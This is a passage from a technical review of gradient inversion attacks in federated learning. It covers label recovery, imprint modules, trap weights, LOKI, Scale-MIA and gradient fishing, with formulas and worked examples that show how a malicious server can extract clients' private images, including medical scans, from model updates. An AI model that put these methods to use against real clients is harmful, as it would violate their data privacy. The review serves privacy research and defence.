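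Shi and colleagues mistakenly credit this paper with their best honest-but-curious result, the recovery of ImageNet pictures from a batch of 100. The paper attacks ImageNet photographs only one at a time. The figure of 100 comes from its summary of earlier work, according to which Geiping and colleagues' attack could reconstruct up to 100 low-resolution images or a single high-resolution one. That summary also overstates the earlier result, since most of the 100 images were unrecognisable.

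Without the mistaken entry, the largest ImageNet batch among the early attacks is 48 photographs, in *See through Gradients*. That paper's main results assume known batch statistics. The correction therefore widens the gap that Shi and colleagues saw between honest-but-curious and malicious servers on images.

### How the gradient reveals labels

The server can often work out the labels from the gradient. The last layer of a classifier gives each class a score, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias of class c is p_c − 1 if the image belongs to that class and p_c if it does not, where p_c is the probability the network assigns to class c. For a single image, only the entry for the correct class is negative, so the server can identify the label from the signs.

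For a batch of B images, the same entry is an average,

p̄_c − n_c / B,

where p̄_c is the average probability of class c and n_c is the number of images in that class. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1, and a batch of 16 contains three dogs and one ship. The entry for dogs is 0.1 − 3/16 = −0.0875. The entry for ships is 0.1 − 1/16 = 0.0375, so its sign no longer shows that there is a ship.

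The method in *See through Gradients* picks the classes with the lowest values, one for each image in the batch. This works if all the labels differ. If three images are dogs, it lists "dog" once and fills the other two places with classes that may not be in the batch. Huang and colleagues point out that the method cannot be used to determine how many images share a label, or which ones.

Repeated labels are hard to avoid. A batch of 16 CIFAR-10 images always has them because the dataset has only ten classes. Even with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 48 images drawn evenly across classes have about a 32% chance of all having different labels, and 100 images have less than a 1% chance. When Huang and colleagues had the attack search for the labels along with the images, its reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images became visibly worse. They describe this as the worst case for the attacker and do not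 give a score.

Later methods can also estimate how many images belong to each class, as Du and colleagues note in their review. In the example above, an attacker who knows that the average probability is 0.1 can calculate 16 × (0.1 + 0.0875) = 3 dogs. In a trained network, the average probability depends on the private images, so the attacker has to estimate it. The labels are therefore a weaker obstacle than Huang and colleagues' test suggests. But even an exact count does not separate the three dogs from one another, and Guo and colleagues found that the search struggles to do this.

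### Tests under more realistic training

This question has already influenced decisions about real projects. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmissions after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the providers' model weights might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the project went no further. The pilot used tabular patient data, whereas nearly all the evidence on gradient inversion concerns images.

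Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia, several of whom had worked on *See through Gradients*, argue that earlier studies let clients train with fixed statistics, as in inference mode. Real clients normally update the statistics as they train, and Geiping and colleagues' attack failed on such a client even when it had only one image. The Nvidia group's attack accounts for these changes by taking the running averages from the client's update and penalising dummy images whose statistics differ from them. It also starts from the average of many public chest X-rays instead of random noise.

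The test of the attack used nine simulated clients that trained a ResNet-18, already trained on ImageNet, to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight clients had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. The ninth had one image and took one training step per round. Only the ninth client's data leaked. The reconstructions for the other clients, even the one with just eight images in two batches of four, were no closer to their images than the average X-ray the attack had started from. In later rounds, these reconstructions looked like real chest X-rays but did not match any in the training set.

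Du and colleagues covered a wider range of settings, running four attacks on ResNet-18 with batches of up to 100 images and resolutions of up to 512 by 512 pixels. One of the attacks used batch statistics. The attacks worked well only for batches of fewer than 30 images at resolutions below 64 by 64. Du and colleagues also ranked the attackers' assumptions on a scale from 0, for information that any server has, to 5, for malicious behaviour, and put knowledge of batch statistics at 4. A malicious server may also need to know something about the data, such as how image brightness varies, but not the statistics of the private batch.

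They also prove that if a batch contains more pixel values than the network has weights, some other batch will produce the same gradient. A ResNet-18 has about 11.7 million weights, so 78 photographs of 224 by 224 pixels are enough. But 30 images of 64 by 64 pixels contain only about 370,000 values, so in practice the attacks failed well below this limit.

Extra local steps reduced reconstruction quality more. For four CIFAR-10 images, the LPIPS of a pixel-search attack rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight. In tests where each step used a different batch, knowing the client's training settings hardly helped. After ten steps, the score was 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it. Du and colleagues also attacked nine networks over 100 rounds of training and found that the attack worked only in the early rounds. On VGG-11, an older convolutional network,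 PSNR stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds.

Valadi and colleagues, several of whom work at the federated learning company Scaleout Systems, gave the attacker nearly every advantage: known labels, one local step and, in most tests, a single image. They still recovered little from current ImageNet networks at 224 by 224 pixels. Reconstructions from Swin-T, a type of vision transformer, showed coarse shapes and colours, while those from its successor SwinV2-T and three other networks showed only faint colours or noise. Adding a second image to the batch reduced the Swin-T reconstruction to noise too. Most of these networks don't use batch normalisation, and the attacker estimated their feature statistics from other images.

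In convolutional networks that use batch normalisation, small design choices greatly affected how much leaked. With batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct recognisable content from a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution, but not from one that normalises afterwards. The second network also leaked when clients trained in inference mode, probably because the mean and variance used for normalisation then no longer depend on the private batch. For example, a batch of 2 and 6 gives the same outputs as a batch of 10 and 14 when each is normalised by its own mean and variance. With a fixed mean and variance, the outputs differ, so the gradients in later layers can differ too.

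The same held for YOLOv8-nano, a network that locates objects in pictures. The attack recovered faint structure in inference mode and nothing recognisable in training mode. It failed against two other object detectors in both modes. However, each of these tests used a single target image, and the ImageNet target had proved vulnerable on Swin-T, which may make the other networks look safer than they are. Valadi and colleagues also excluded attackers with a trained image generator, and they warn that medical systems often use small, older networks of the kind that leaked.

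### Fan and colleagues' case that leakage persists

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*. Their attack, FedLeak, searches directly for pixels, without batch statistics or an image generator. It estimates the number of images in each class from the last layer's gradient, then adjusts the labels during the search. It matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, because these tend to respond most to changes in the image. It also blends the slopes of its objective at two nearby points, which keeps it from overshooting where the slope changes quickly.

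Fan and colleagues surveyed published systems and software to choose realistic settings. They simulated 100 clients, mostly with a ResNet-10 pretrained on ImageNet, and attacked at six points between the start of training and round 10,000. The table gives average PSNR in decibels for one local step.

| Images | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.1 | 21.3 | 19.8 |
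| ImageNet | 20.1 | 19.1 | 19.0 |
| Skin lesions | 23.4 | 22.5 | 22.2 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 18.4 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

The attack from *See through Gradients* scored 11.3 decibels on the CIFAR-10 batches of 16. Repeated labels did not stop FedLeak. The tissue images have only five classes, so every batch contained many repeats. Clients whose images all belonged to one class were slightly easier to attack than clients with all five (18.8 against 17.7 decibels). When all the images belong to one class, the server at least cannot assign them the wrong labels.

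More local steps also weaken this attack. On the tissue images, with batches of 16, PSNR fell from 18.4 decibels after one step to 15.6 after four and 13.6 after twelve, which is roughly one pass through a client's 200 images. After twelve steps, three volunteers judged that 20.4% of FedLeak's reconstructions showed the same things as the originals, compared with 0.35% for an older attack that uses an image generator.

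### Why the studies disagree

All of these studies found that larger batches or more local steps make reconstruction harder. They disagree most about a single step with a moderate batch. Fan and colleagues report 19 decibels for 64 ImageNet photographs, while Valadi and colleagues could not recover even two. The studies differ in network, initial weights, stage of training and batch size, and Carletti and colleagues observe that gradient matching depends heavily on all four and is not guaranteed to converge.

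| Study | Networks | Statistics | Most favourable result | Where the attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Pretrained ResNet-18 | Running averages from the client | One X-ray, one step | Clients with eight or more images |
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18 and others | Known in some tests | Fewer than 30 images below 64 × 64 pixels | Later rounds; several local steps |
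| Valadi and colleagues | Current classifiers and object detectors | Calculated or estimated | One photograph, in part | Two photographs |
| Fan and colleagues | Mostly pretrained ResNet-10 | None | 64 photographs at 19 decibels | About four in five images after 12 steps |

The choice of network probably explains much of the gap. Fan and colleagues mostly attacked small convolutional networks, and FedLeak did worse on a vision transformer (15.6 decibels for batches of 32 tissue images, against 17.7 on ResNet-10). Their results also may not carry over to standard networks. When Zhu, Yang and colleagues tested FedLeak, it did much worse in their usual setup than with its released code, which uses the sigmoid instead of ReLU. Until someone reproduces Fan and colleagues' scores with ReLU, those scores are weak evidence about the networks that most clients train.

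The findings on training stage are harder to reconcile. Du and colleagues saw leakage only in the early rounds, whereas Hatamizadeh and colleagues got better reconstructions in later ones. Fan and colleagues scored 19.6 decibels against random initial weights and 17.7 against pretrained ones in the first round, with little change after several rounds. Unlike the others, the X-ray attack started from an average X-ray and used the client's running averages. These running averages may be more informative once the network has learned what X-rays look like. The later reconstructions may also look better simply because they resemble X-rays in general, as they did for the clients with several images.

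The studies also define success differently. Du and colleagues treated images with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. FedLeak's images scored 0.34 after twelve steps, which fails this standard, yet volunteers recognised a fifth of them. Huang and colleagues described CIFAR-10 reconstructions with an average LPIPS of 0.45 as visually similar to the originals. Valadi and colleagues judged reconstructions partly by eye because SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that scores identical images as 1, hardly separated success from failure. One set of readable reconstructions scored 0.040, and a set with no meaningful content scored 0.041.

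A disagreement about why the search fails underlies these differences. Fan and colleagues blame the search method. On a small fully connected network, they found that an older attack stopped at images whose gradients were 0.15 to 0.2 away from the true one. Adding visible noise to the true image moved its gradient by less than 0.1, so the attack had stopped too early rather than found a false solution with a matching gradient. Restarting it did not help.

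Valadi and colleagues think that the gradients of modern networks do not contain enough usable information. They moved in small steps along a straight line from random noise to the true image, and at each step compared how much the objective fell in that direction and in ten random directions. For the three object detectors in training mode, at least one random direction lowered it more 88 to 97% of the time. A search that starts from noise therefore has nothing to guide it towards the image. There may still be only one image that fits the gradient, which a step-by-step search cannot find but a different kind of attack might.

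## Modified layers that separate a batch: imprint modules and trap weights

A malicious server can compute images directly from an update instead of searching for them. It chooses the weights of a fully connected layer, which determine the inputs each row responds to. If a row responds to only one input in the batch, dividing the row's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns that input exactly. Two groups used this in 2021 to extract much of a batch from a single update. Fowl and colleagues added an imprint module, which sorts images into bins. Boenisch and colleagues used trap weights, which make each row of an existing layer respond to few inputs.

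### How bins separate a batch

An imprint module is a linear layer followed by ReLU, which the server can place in front of the rest of the network. Its rows all have the same weights, so they all compute the same quantity h(x) from an image x. If each weight is 1/m, where m is the number of pixel values, h(x) is the image's average brightness. Only the biases differ. Row i has the bias −cᵢ and the output

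ReLU(h(x) − cᵢ),

which is zero unless the image is brighter than the cut-off cᵢ. The cut-offs rise from row to row and divide the range of brightness into k bins. The server spaces them so that a typical image is equally likely to fall into any bin.

The gradient of row l mixes all the images brighter than cₗ. The gradient of the next row mixes the same images, except for those between the two cut-offs. If exactly one image x lies between them, the server can recover it by subtracting one row from the other:

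x = (∂L/∂wₗ − ∂L/∂wₗ₊₁) / (∂L/∂bₗ − ∂L/∂bₗ₊₁).

The example batch has three images of two pixels each: A = (0.2, 0.4), B = (0.6, 0.4) and C = (0.9, 0.7). Their average brightnesses are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and their output gradients are 2, 1 and 3. The table leaves out the division by the batch size because it cancels.

| Row | Cut-off | Images in the mixture | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
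| 1 | 0.2 | A, B, C | (3.7, 3.3) | 6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | B, C | (3.3, 2.5) | 4 |
| 3 | 0.6 | C | (2.7, 2.1) | 3 |

B and C contribute the same amounts to rows 1 and 2, so they cancel when the server subtracts row 2 from row 1. This leaves (0.4, 0.8) and 2, and dividing the first by the second gives (0.2, 0.4), which is A. Subtracting row 3 from row 2 gives B in the same way, and row 3 gives C directly. Without the cut-off at 0.4, A and B would share a bin, and the server would get the blend (0.33, 0.4).

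The cancellation works only if an image has the same output gradient in both rows, which is not true of an ordinary network. If C had an output gradient of 3 in row 1 but 1 in row 2, the subtraction would leave 2C. The server prevents this by giving all the rows identical connections to the next layer, or by averaging their outputs, so that a small change in any active row's output has the same effect on the loss.

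### How many images the server recovers

The server recovers an exact copy of an image if no other image falls into its bin. Fowl and colleagues calculated that 156 bins are enough to recover just over half of a batch of 64. Their proof counts the ways of distributing 64 images over 156 bins and treats these patterns as equally likely, which they are not if the images are independent. For example, two images and two bins allow three patterns: both images in the first bin, both in the second, or one in each. If these were equally likely, the images would be in different bins a third of the time. Independent images are in different bins half the time, just as two coin tosses differ half the time.

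If n images fall independently into k equally likely bins, each of the other n − 1 images misses a given image's bin with probability 1 − 1/k. The expected share of images recovered is therefore

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ⁻¹,

or about 67% for 64 images and 156 bins. This estimate does not come from the paper, but later measurements agree with the formula. Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues (2023), in *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, tested the imprint module on summed updates from 6,400 images, with four bins per image. The formula predicts 78% for this case, while equally likely patterns would give 64%. The attack recovered 77.1% of CIFAR-100 images and 77.7% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

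For large batches, the share depends almost entirely on the number of bins per image. One bin per image gives 37%, two give 61%, four give 78% and ten give 90%. The share therefore stays the same as the batch grows if the server adds bins in proportion. This is the best support for the claim by Shi and colleagues that malicious attacks work on arbitrarily large batches.

Higher resolution does not make the recovered images less accurate either, because the division returns every pixel value. But each bin needs one weight per pixel value, or 150,528 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The 156 bins in the example need 23.5 million weights, twice as many as a ResNet-18. Larger batches and images therefore increase the number of weights this attack needs, whereas they make gradient matching less accurate.

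In their main experiment, Fowl and colleagues placed 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked a batch of 64 ImageNet photographs. The average PSNR of 75.75 decibels is misleading because images copied down to rounding error can score well over 100 decibels and dominate the average. The mean squared error over the whole batch was 0.0183, which converts to a PSNR of only 17.4 decibels. The share of identifiable images is more informative. For 42 of the 64 photographs (65.6%), the reconstruction was closer in pixels to the original than to any other image of the same class in the validation set.

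The paper also reports results for Geiping and colleagues' gradient-matching attack on an unmodified ResNet-18 with the same batch size. The attack identified four of the 64 images (6.3%) by the same measure. This is better evidence that a malicious server has an advantage than a comparison across papers, because the dataset, network and measure are the same. Gradient matching also did poorly on the network with the imprint module, although subtraction could extract the images from the same gradient.

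An attacker who wants only one image needs two rows, with a narrow bin between their cut-offs. Fowl and colleagues recovered a photograph of a minibus this way from a gradient averaged over 16,384 images. The recovered photograph had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 161 decibels, and they had to blank out the licence plate before publishing it. The two rows contain about 300,000 weights, less than 3% of the number in a ResNet-18, regardless of batch size.

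The paper estimates that this version, with a well-chosen bin, isolates an image in one batch out of four, but this again assumes equally likely patterns. If each image falls into the bin independently with probability 1/n, the bin contains exactly one image about 37% of the time. A server that repeats the attack over many rounds would therefore collect images steadily.

### What the server needs to know about the data

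The server has to know roughly how brightness varies across the clients' images to space the cut-offs, but it does not need the labels. Fowl and colleagues found that 0.1% of ImageNet was enough for a close estimate. In the main experiment they assumed a normal distribution, which fits image brightness imperfectly. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, raised the share of identifiable images from 65.6% to 71.9%.

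The rows can also measure properties other than brightness. Measuring how strongly an image matches a particular wave pattern gave 79.7%, and a random weighting of the pixels gave 75%. Random weightings also suit text and other non-image data, because a sum of many random contributions is often close to a normal distribution. All these shares exceed the 61% that the formula predicts for 64 images and 128 bins, but they probably include some blends in which one image dominates.

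The module can sit deeper in the network if the server sets the earlier layers to pass the image through unchanged, except for any shrinking those layers do. In a ResNet-18, a module before the first block returns images of 56 by 56 pixels, and one before the final pooling layer returns images of 7 by 7. At 56 by 56, each bin needs only 9,408 weights, so the server can trade detail for a smaller module.

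### Trap weights

Boenisch and colleagues leave the architecture unchanged and reset the weights of a fully connected layer with ReLU. The server makes a random half of each row's weights negative and sets the other half to the same values with their signs flipped, shuffled and multiplied by a factor s slightly below 1. Because pixel values are never negative, the weighted sum is usually negative and the ReLU outputs zero. A row's output is nonzero only for an image that is bright where the row's weights are positive.

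With s = 0.9, a row might have the weights −1, −2, 0.9 and 1.8. A grey image with the value 0.5 everywhere gives −0.15, which ReLU turns into zero. An image with the values 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8 gives 1.45 and activates the row. Each row has its weights in a different random order, so different rows tend to isolate different images.

The factor s needs careful tuning. For ImageNet batches of 100 images and a layer of 1,000 rows, the best value was 0.99, which recovered 45.7% of the images. At 0.97, almost no row responded to any image, and only 1.3% of the images were recovered. At 0.995, nearly every row responded, usually to several images, and 5.5% were recovered. The best value was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for MNIST.

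The server can tune s on a small sample of similar data, on images that leak from an ordinary first round, or on a public dataset with images of the same size. The value tuned on CIFAR-10 was also the best for CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the server recovered 26% of the images with that value, compared with 40% with the best value and 22% with unmodified weights.

The table gives the percentage of inputs recovered with zero error. The IMDB model had 1,000 rows.

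| Batch size | IMDB, ordinary weights | IMDB, trap weights | ImageNet, trap weights, 1,000 rows | ImageNet, trap weights, 3,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90.0 | 100 | 59.5 | 64.0 |
| 50 | 55.2 | 96.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 |
| 100 | 25.4 | 65.4 | 45.7 | 57.9 |
| 200 | 12.8 | 25.5 | 28.8 | 40.4 |

On film reviews, trap weights help most with batches of 50 to 100, because ordinary weights already expose most of a small batch. At 200, even the number of recovered reviews falls, from about 65 to 51. For images, the paper gives results with ordinary weights only for batches of 100 with 1,000 rows. In that setting, trap weights raised the share of images recovered from 22% to 46% on ImageNet, from 26% to 54% on CIFAR-10, and from 6% to 54% on MNIST. Recovering more than half of a batch of 100 ImageNet images, the paper's headline result, requires 3,000 rows.

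Repeated labels make gradient matching much harder, but they matter little here. When all 100 CIFAR-10 images came from one class, trap weights still recovered between 35% and 56% of them, depending on the class.

Trap weights use rows less efficiently than an imprint module's bins do. On ImageNet, 51% of the active rows isolated a single image with trap weights, compared with 4% with ordinary random weights. Those roughly 340 rows recovered only 46 different images, or about seven rows per image. Boenisch and colleagues found that an imprint module needed about 150 rows to recover the same share of ImageNet images, and about 200 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST it needed about 400, because the digits all have black backgrounds and often fall into the same bins.

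The attack also depends on the architecture. In most image networks, the server first has to make the convolutional layers pass the image through unchanged, using filters whose weights are all zero except for a 1 at the centre. The layers also need enough channels to hold every pixel value. Pooling layers reduce the resolution, and dropout, which randomly switches off some values during training, removes parts of the image. Exact recovery becomes much harder with leaky ReLU, an activation function that lets negative outputs through at a reduced strength, because every image then contributes to every row.

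### Local training and many clients

Both attacks are simplest when the server sees the gradient of one batch from one client. Under FedAvg, a client changes the weights between local steps, so an image may contribute different amounts to neighbouring rows and no longer cancel. Fowl and colleagues therefore designed a version of the imprint module that needs no subtraction. It replaces ReLU with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and is flat on both sides. With δᵢ for the width of bin i, the row computes

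(h(x) − cᵢ) / δᵢ,

which lies between 0 and 1 only for images in that bin. For a bin from 0.4 to 0.6, a brightness of 0.5 gives 0.5. A brightness of 0.8 gives 2, where the function is flat, so the image contributes nothing to the row's gradient.

In a test on 64 ImageNet photographs, which a client used in eight local steps of eight images each, this version identified 70.3% of the photographs, slightly more than the original module did with a single step. The average PSNR fell from 75.75 to 32.65 decibels, which still corresponds to a typical error of only 0.02 per pixel. Some photographs appeared twice because the bins shifted during training.

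Trap weights also work under FedAvg if the network is fully connected. With local batches of ten CIFAR-10 images, Boenisch and colleagues recovered 58% of a client's data after one pass through the data and 62% after five. In convolutional networks, local training changes the filters meant to pass the image through. On ImageNet, the reconstructions were nearly exact after one pass but had large errors after two.

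Averaging over many clients is a bigger problem for trap weights than for imprint modules. On MNIST, the share of images recovered fell from more than half to 2% when Boenisch and colleagues averaged 20 batches of 100 images. Adding rows in proportion to the number of images does not fully solve this. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used ten rows per image in *LOKI*, and the share still fell as the number of clients rose from 1 to 50. This is probably because adding trap rows does not make each row more selective, whereas adding bins to an imprint module makes each bin narrower. The server can lower s to make the rows more selective, but some images then activate no row.

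Bins work with many clients under FedSGD, but the FedAvg version fails because of rounding. More images require more bins, so the bins become narrower, and dividing by a smaller δᵢ makes the weights larger. Computers usually store these weights with about seven significant digits, so adding 0.00001 to a weight of 1,000 changes nothing. In tests with 64 CIFAR-100 images per client, the share of images recovered fell to 7.6% with 15 clients and to less than 1% with 30.

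LOKI solves this by keeping the clients' images apart inside the summed update. It places a convolutional layer in front of the bins and gives each client a different set of filters. The first client's filters pass the red, green and blue values of its images through channels 1 to 3 and set every other channel to zero. The second client's filters use channels 4 to 6, and so on. When secure aggregation adds up the updates, only the first client contributes anything other than zeros to the weights that connect channels 1 to 3 to the bins. The server can then read each client's images separately and tell whose they are.

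The number of bins now depends only on how many images each client has. For 100 clients with 64 images each, LOKI needs 256 bins, while the imprint module needs 25,600. However, the bins' biases are not separate for each client, so the sum mixes them and the server cannot divide by them. Instead, it rescales each recovered image so that its largest value is 1. An image whose largest value was below 1 comes out too bright but otherwise looks the same.

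To reduce rounding errors further, LOKI multiplies the image by a factor such as 100 in the convolutional layer and divides the weights of the bins by the same factor. Local training then changes these weights by a larger proportion. Once an image activates a row, the row's weights move so far that images in later steps rarely activate it, so the first image stays unmixed. On CIFAR-100, raising the factor from 1 to 500 increased the share of images recovered from 73% to 85%.

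In the main test, 100 clients trained for five passes through 64 images each, and the server received only the sum of their updates. LOKI recovered 5,290 of the 6,400 CIFAR-100 images (83%), 81% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 77% of the MNIST digits. The best earlier approach, which combined an imprint module with a method for isolating one client, recovered 50 CIFAR-100 images. These counts include only images that were alone in their row. A reconstruction counted if its structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was above 0.5, which allows some error.

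LOKI can also learn the cut-offs during the attack. The server starts with a rough guess, identifies which bins returned a single image, and uses them to correct the spacing for each client. In a test on OrganAMNIST, a set of medical scans, each client had only one organ class, and the number of recovered images rose by 62% after one round of learning.

If clients refuse different models, the server can send all of them the same one. The scaling factor still prevents the rounding problem, and Zhao and colleagues report only a slightly lower share of recovered images. But the layer has to be as large as the ordinary imprint module, and the server no longer learns which client an image came from.

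### What the extra weights cost

Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues calculated how much these modules add to the model's size when each client has a batch of 64 images. Their figures assume four bins per image and a second linear layer, which restores the original image size and doubles the number of weights. The last column shows the increase when each client has separate channels, as in LOKI, and only the nonzero weights are stored.

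| Images | Imprint module, 100 clients | Imprint module, 1,000 clients | Separate channels, 1,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (28 × 28, grey) | 153 MB | 1,532 MB | 4.6 MB |
| CIFAR-100 (32 × 32) | 600 MB | 6,001 MB | 18.3 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64) | 2,400 MB | 24,001 MB | 72.4 MB |
| ImageNet (256 × 256) | 38,401 MB | 384,002 MB | 1,153 MB |

For comparison, a ResNet-50 takes up 97 MB. Even for a single client with 64 ImageNet photographs, the imprint module would take up 384 MB, about four times as much. A server could halve the module's size by leaving out the second layer and passing on only the sum of the bins' outputs, an option Fowl and colleagues mention. For 1,000 clients, the module would still be far too large for any phone.

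Training also takes longer. An unmodified ResNet-50 on an ordinary processor takes 2.1 seconds for one update on a batch of 64 small images. For an attack on 1,000 clients, the imprint module adds 21.9 seconds to each update, and separate channels add 6.5 seconds.

Separate channels make the download small, but not the upload. Secure aggregation also masks the zeros with random values, so the client has to send every number. For 100 clients with CIFAR-100 images, each client downloads 18 MB of extra weights and uploads 303 MB. For 1,000 clients with ImageNet photographs, the upload would be about 192,000 MB. Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues consider it unrealistic to extract large images at full resolution from many clients at once. They suggest that a server could shrink the images first, which would lose some detail. The attack can in principle reach very large batches, but clients' memory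 and connections limit it in practice.

### Bins in the model's own layers

*Scale-MIA* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, NDSS 2025) adds no layers to the model. Many image classifiers consist of an encoder, which compresses a picture into a list of features, followed by linear layers that choose the class. The attack puts the bins in the first two of these linear layers, so subtraction recovers each image's features instead of its pixels.

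The server trains the encoder in advance on images similar to the clients', together with a decoder that reconstructs an image from its features. It also measures how the average feature value varies and uses this to set the cut-offs. It then sends the clients a model with the agreed architecture, but whose weights implement the trained encoder and the bins. Once the server has the summed update, it extracts the features and runs them through the decoder.

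On a convolutional network with 1,024 neurons in the first linear layer, the attack recovered 93% of a batch of 64 CIFAR-10 images. The share fell to 85% for a batch of 256, 71% for 512 and 48% for 1,024. A batch here means all the clients' images together, and an image counts as recovered if its PSNR is above 18 decibels. The table compares three attacks that the same group tested on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 images.

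| Attack | Images recovered | Average PSNR (decibels) | Adds layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imprint module | 83% | 104.0 | Yes |
| LOKI | 71% | 38.8 | Yes |
| Scale-MIA | 85% | 27.3 | No |

Scale-MIA recovers about as many images as the imprint module, but they are not exact copies, because the encoder discards detail and the decoder fills it in. The results also depend on the images the server uses to train the decoder. For CIFAR-10, a sample of 500 images, or 1% of the training data, was enough. But when Shi, Wang and colleagues trained the decoder on pictures of monarch butterflies, it recovered 79% of a batch of 256 pictures of another kind of butterfly and only 47% of a batch of frog pictures.

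The model also needs two consecutive linear layers. Some ResNets and vision transformers have only one, so the server would have to add another. The size of the existing layer limits how many images the attack can separate, and the researchers advise keeping the batch size below half the layer's number of neurons. By the formula for independent images, a layer with 1,024 neurons would isolate only about 12 of the 6,400 images in LOKI's main test.

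## Isolating one example or one user: magnified gradients, fake clients and malicious clients

Imprint modules and trap weights need a large fully connected layer because they separate many images at once. To isolate one image at a time, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, changed only the last layer of an ordinary image classifier so that one example's gradient dominates the average. The server can then invert this gradient with any attack that works on a single image. The server adds no layers and can send every client the same model. Secure aggregation does not stop the attack, because a sum over many clients acts like one larger batch.

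### How gradient fishing works

Images that a classifier gets wrong have larger gradients than images it gets right. The last layer gives class c the score w_c · f + b_c, where f is the list of features that the earlier layers computed from the image. As in label recovery, the gradient of the loss with respect to that score is p_c − 1 for an image of class c and p_c for any other image, where p_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c.

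To pick out class c, the server sets the weights of all other classes to zero and their biases to a large number. With zero weights, the other classes' scores no longer depend on the image, so only the score of class c passes a gradient back to the earlier layers. The large biases push p_c, the predicted probability of class c, close to zero for every image.

Suppose there are three classes, and an image gets a score of 2 for class c and 10 for each of the others. Then p_c is 0.00017. The image passes back −0.99983 if it belongs to class c and 0.00017 otherwise, which is about 6,000 times smaller in magnitude. Wen and colleagues set the biases to 1,000, so images from the other classes pass back almost nothing.

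This is enough if the batch contains one image of the class. If it contains several, the server gets the average of their gradients and has to separate them by a feature. It makes the score of class c depend on a single feature f_k,

β (f_k − θ),

and sets all other scores to zero. Here θ is a cutoff and β a large multiplier. Suppose four pictures of goldfish have the feature values 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0. With a cutoff of 1 and a multiplier of 1,000, their scores are −200, 100, 500 and 1,000. The model recognises the last three with near certainty, so they contribute almost nothing. It gets the first one completely wrong, and that picture's gradient dominates the average.

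Pictures of other classes must also stay below the cutoff, or the model would misclassify them as goldfish and they would contribute large gradients too. The server therefore needs a feature that distinguishes the target class. Wen and colleagues found that such features arise on their own in later rounds of training, but their method does not guarantee such a feature at every stage.

### Finding the cutoff

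The server has to place the cutoff so that exactly one image falls below it, and it can do this without outside data. After picking out a class, it can divide the weight gradient in that class's row by the bias gradient to get the average feature values of the client's images in that class.

Phones may take part in training only once, so the server uses one group of clients to estimate how each feature varies, then attacks another group. It chooses the feature whose distribution is closest to normal. If a client has M images of the class, the server sets the cutoff so that each image has a 1/M chance of falling below it. The chance that exactly one does is (1 − 1/M)ᴹ⁻¹, as for an imprint module with one bin per image. This chance hardly depends on the size of the batch. It is 50% for two images and 39% for ten, and falls towards 1/e, or about 37%, as M grows.

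Wen and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated clients, each with ten ImageNet photographs of the same class. The attack isolated one photograph in 39% of cases, none in 35%, two in 18% and three or more in 8%. By the same reasoning, a perfectly placed cutoff would give 39%, 35%, 19% and 7%, so errors in estimating the feature barely affected the attack. Even with a randomly chosen feature, the attack isolated one photograph in 19% of cases.

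Hospitals and other organisations usually take part in every round, which allows a more reliable search. The server first obtains the average feature value of all the images in the class and uses it as the cutoff. In the next round, only images below the cutoff contribute, and the server uses their gradient to calculate a new, lower average for the next cutoff. If each round halves the group, eight rounds reduce 256 images to one. The search relies on the client using the same images each time.

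In tests on 50 clients whose images all had the same label, the search averaged about eight rounds for batches of 256. In the worst case, each cutoff removes only one image, and the search takes as many rounds as there are images. This worst case is unlikely when the feature's values are roughly normally distributed.

Recovering the whole batch is much slower. The number of rounds grows in proportion to n log n for n images, so 256 images take on the order of 2,000 rounds. An imprint module can recover most of such a batch from one update. Fishing therefore supports the claim about arbitrarily large batches in a narrower sense, because the server can find one image in a batch of almost any size but cannot quickly recover them all.

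Some clients' images are also more exposed than others. The search reaches the image with the lowest feature value first, but it may need n log n rounds to reach one near the middle. Wen and colleagues warn that the outliers may belong to underrepresented groups.

### Large batches without sharper images

Isolating a gradient and inverting it are separate problems, and Wen and colleagues ran two tests that show the difference. In one, they combined fishing with APRIL, another group's 2021 attack on vision transformers. APRIL recovers an image's patches by solving equations from the gradient of the first attention layer, without a step-by-step search. It works well on one image but mixes patches from different images when there are more. The table gives the PSNR in decibels of the best reconstruction in a batch of ImageNet photographs, after alignment with the original.

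| Attack | 1 image | 2 images | 64 images | 256 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRIL | 23.3 | 12.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 |
| APRIL with fishing | 23.2 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.5 |

Fishing almost removed the effect of batch size. At 256 images, the typical error per pixel was 0.08 with fishing and APRIL combined, compared with 0.38 for APRIL alone. However, APRIL needed a transformer without layer normalisation or a residual connection in its first block, so this result does not apply to a standard transformer. Fishing itself works without such changes.

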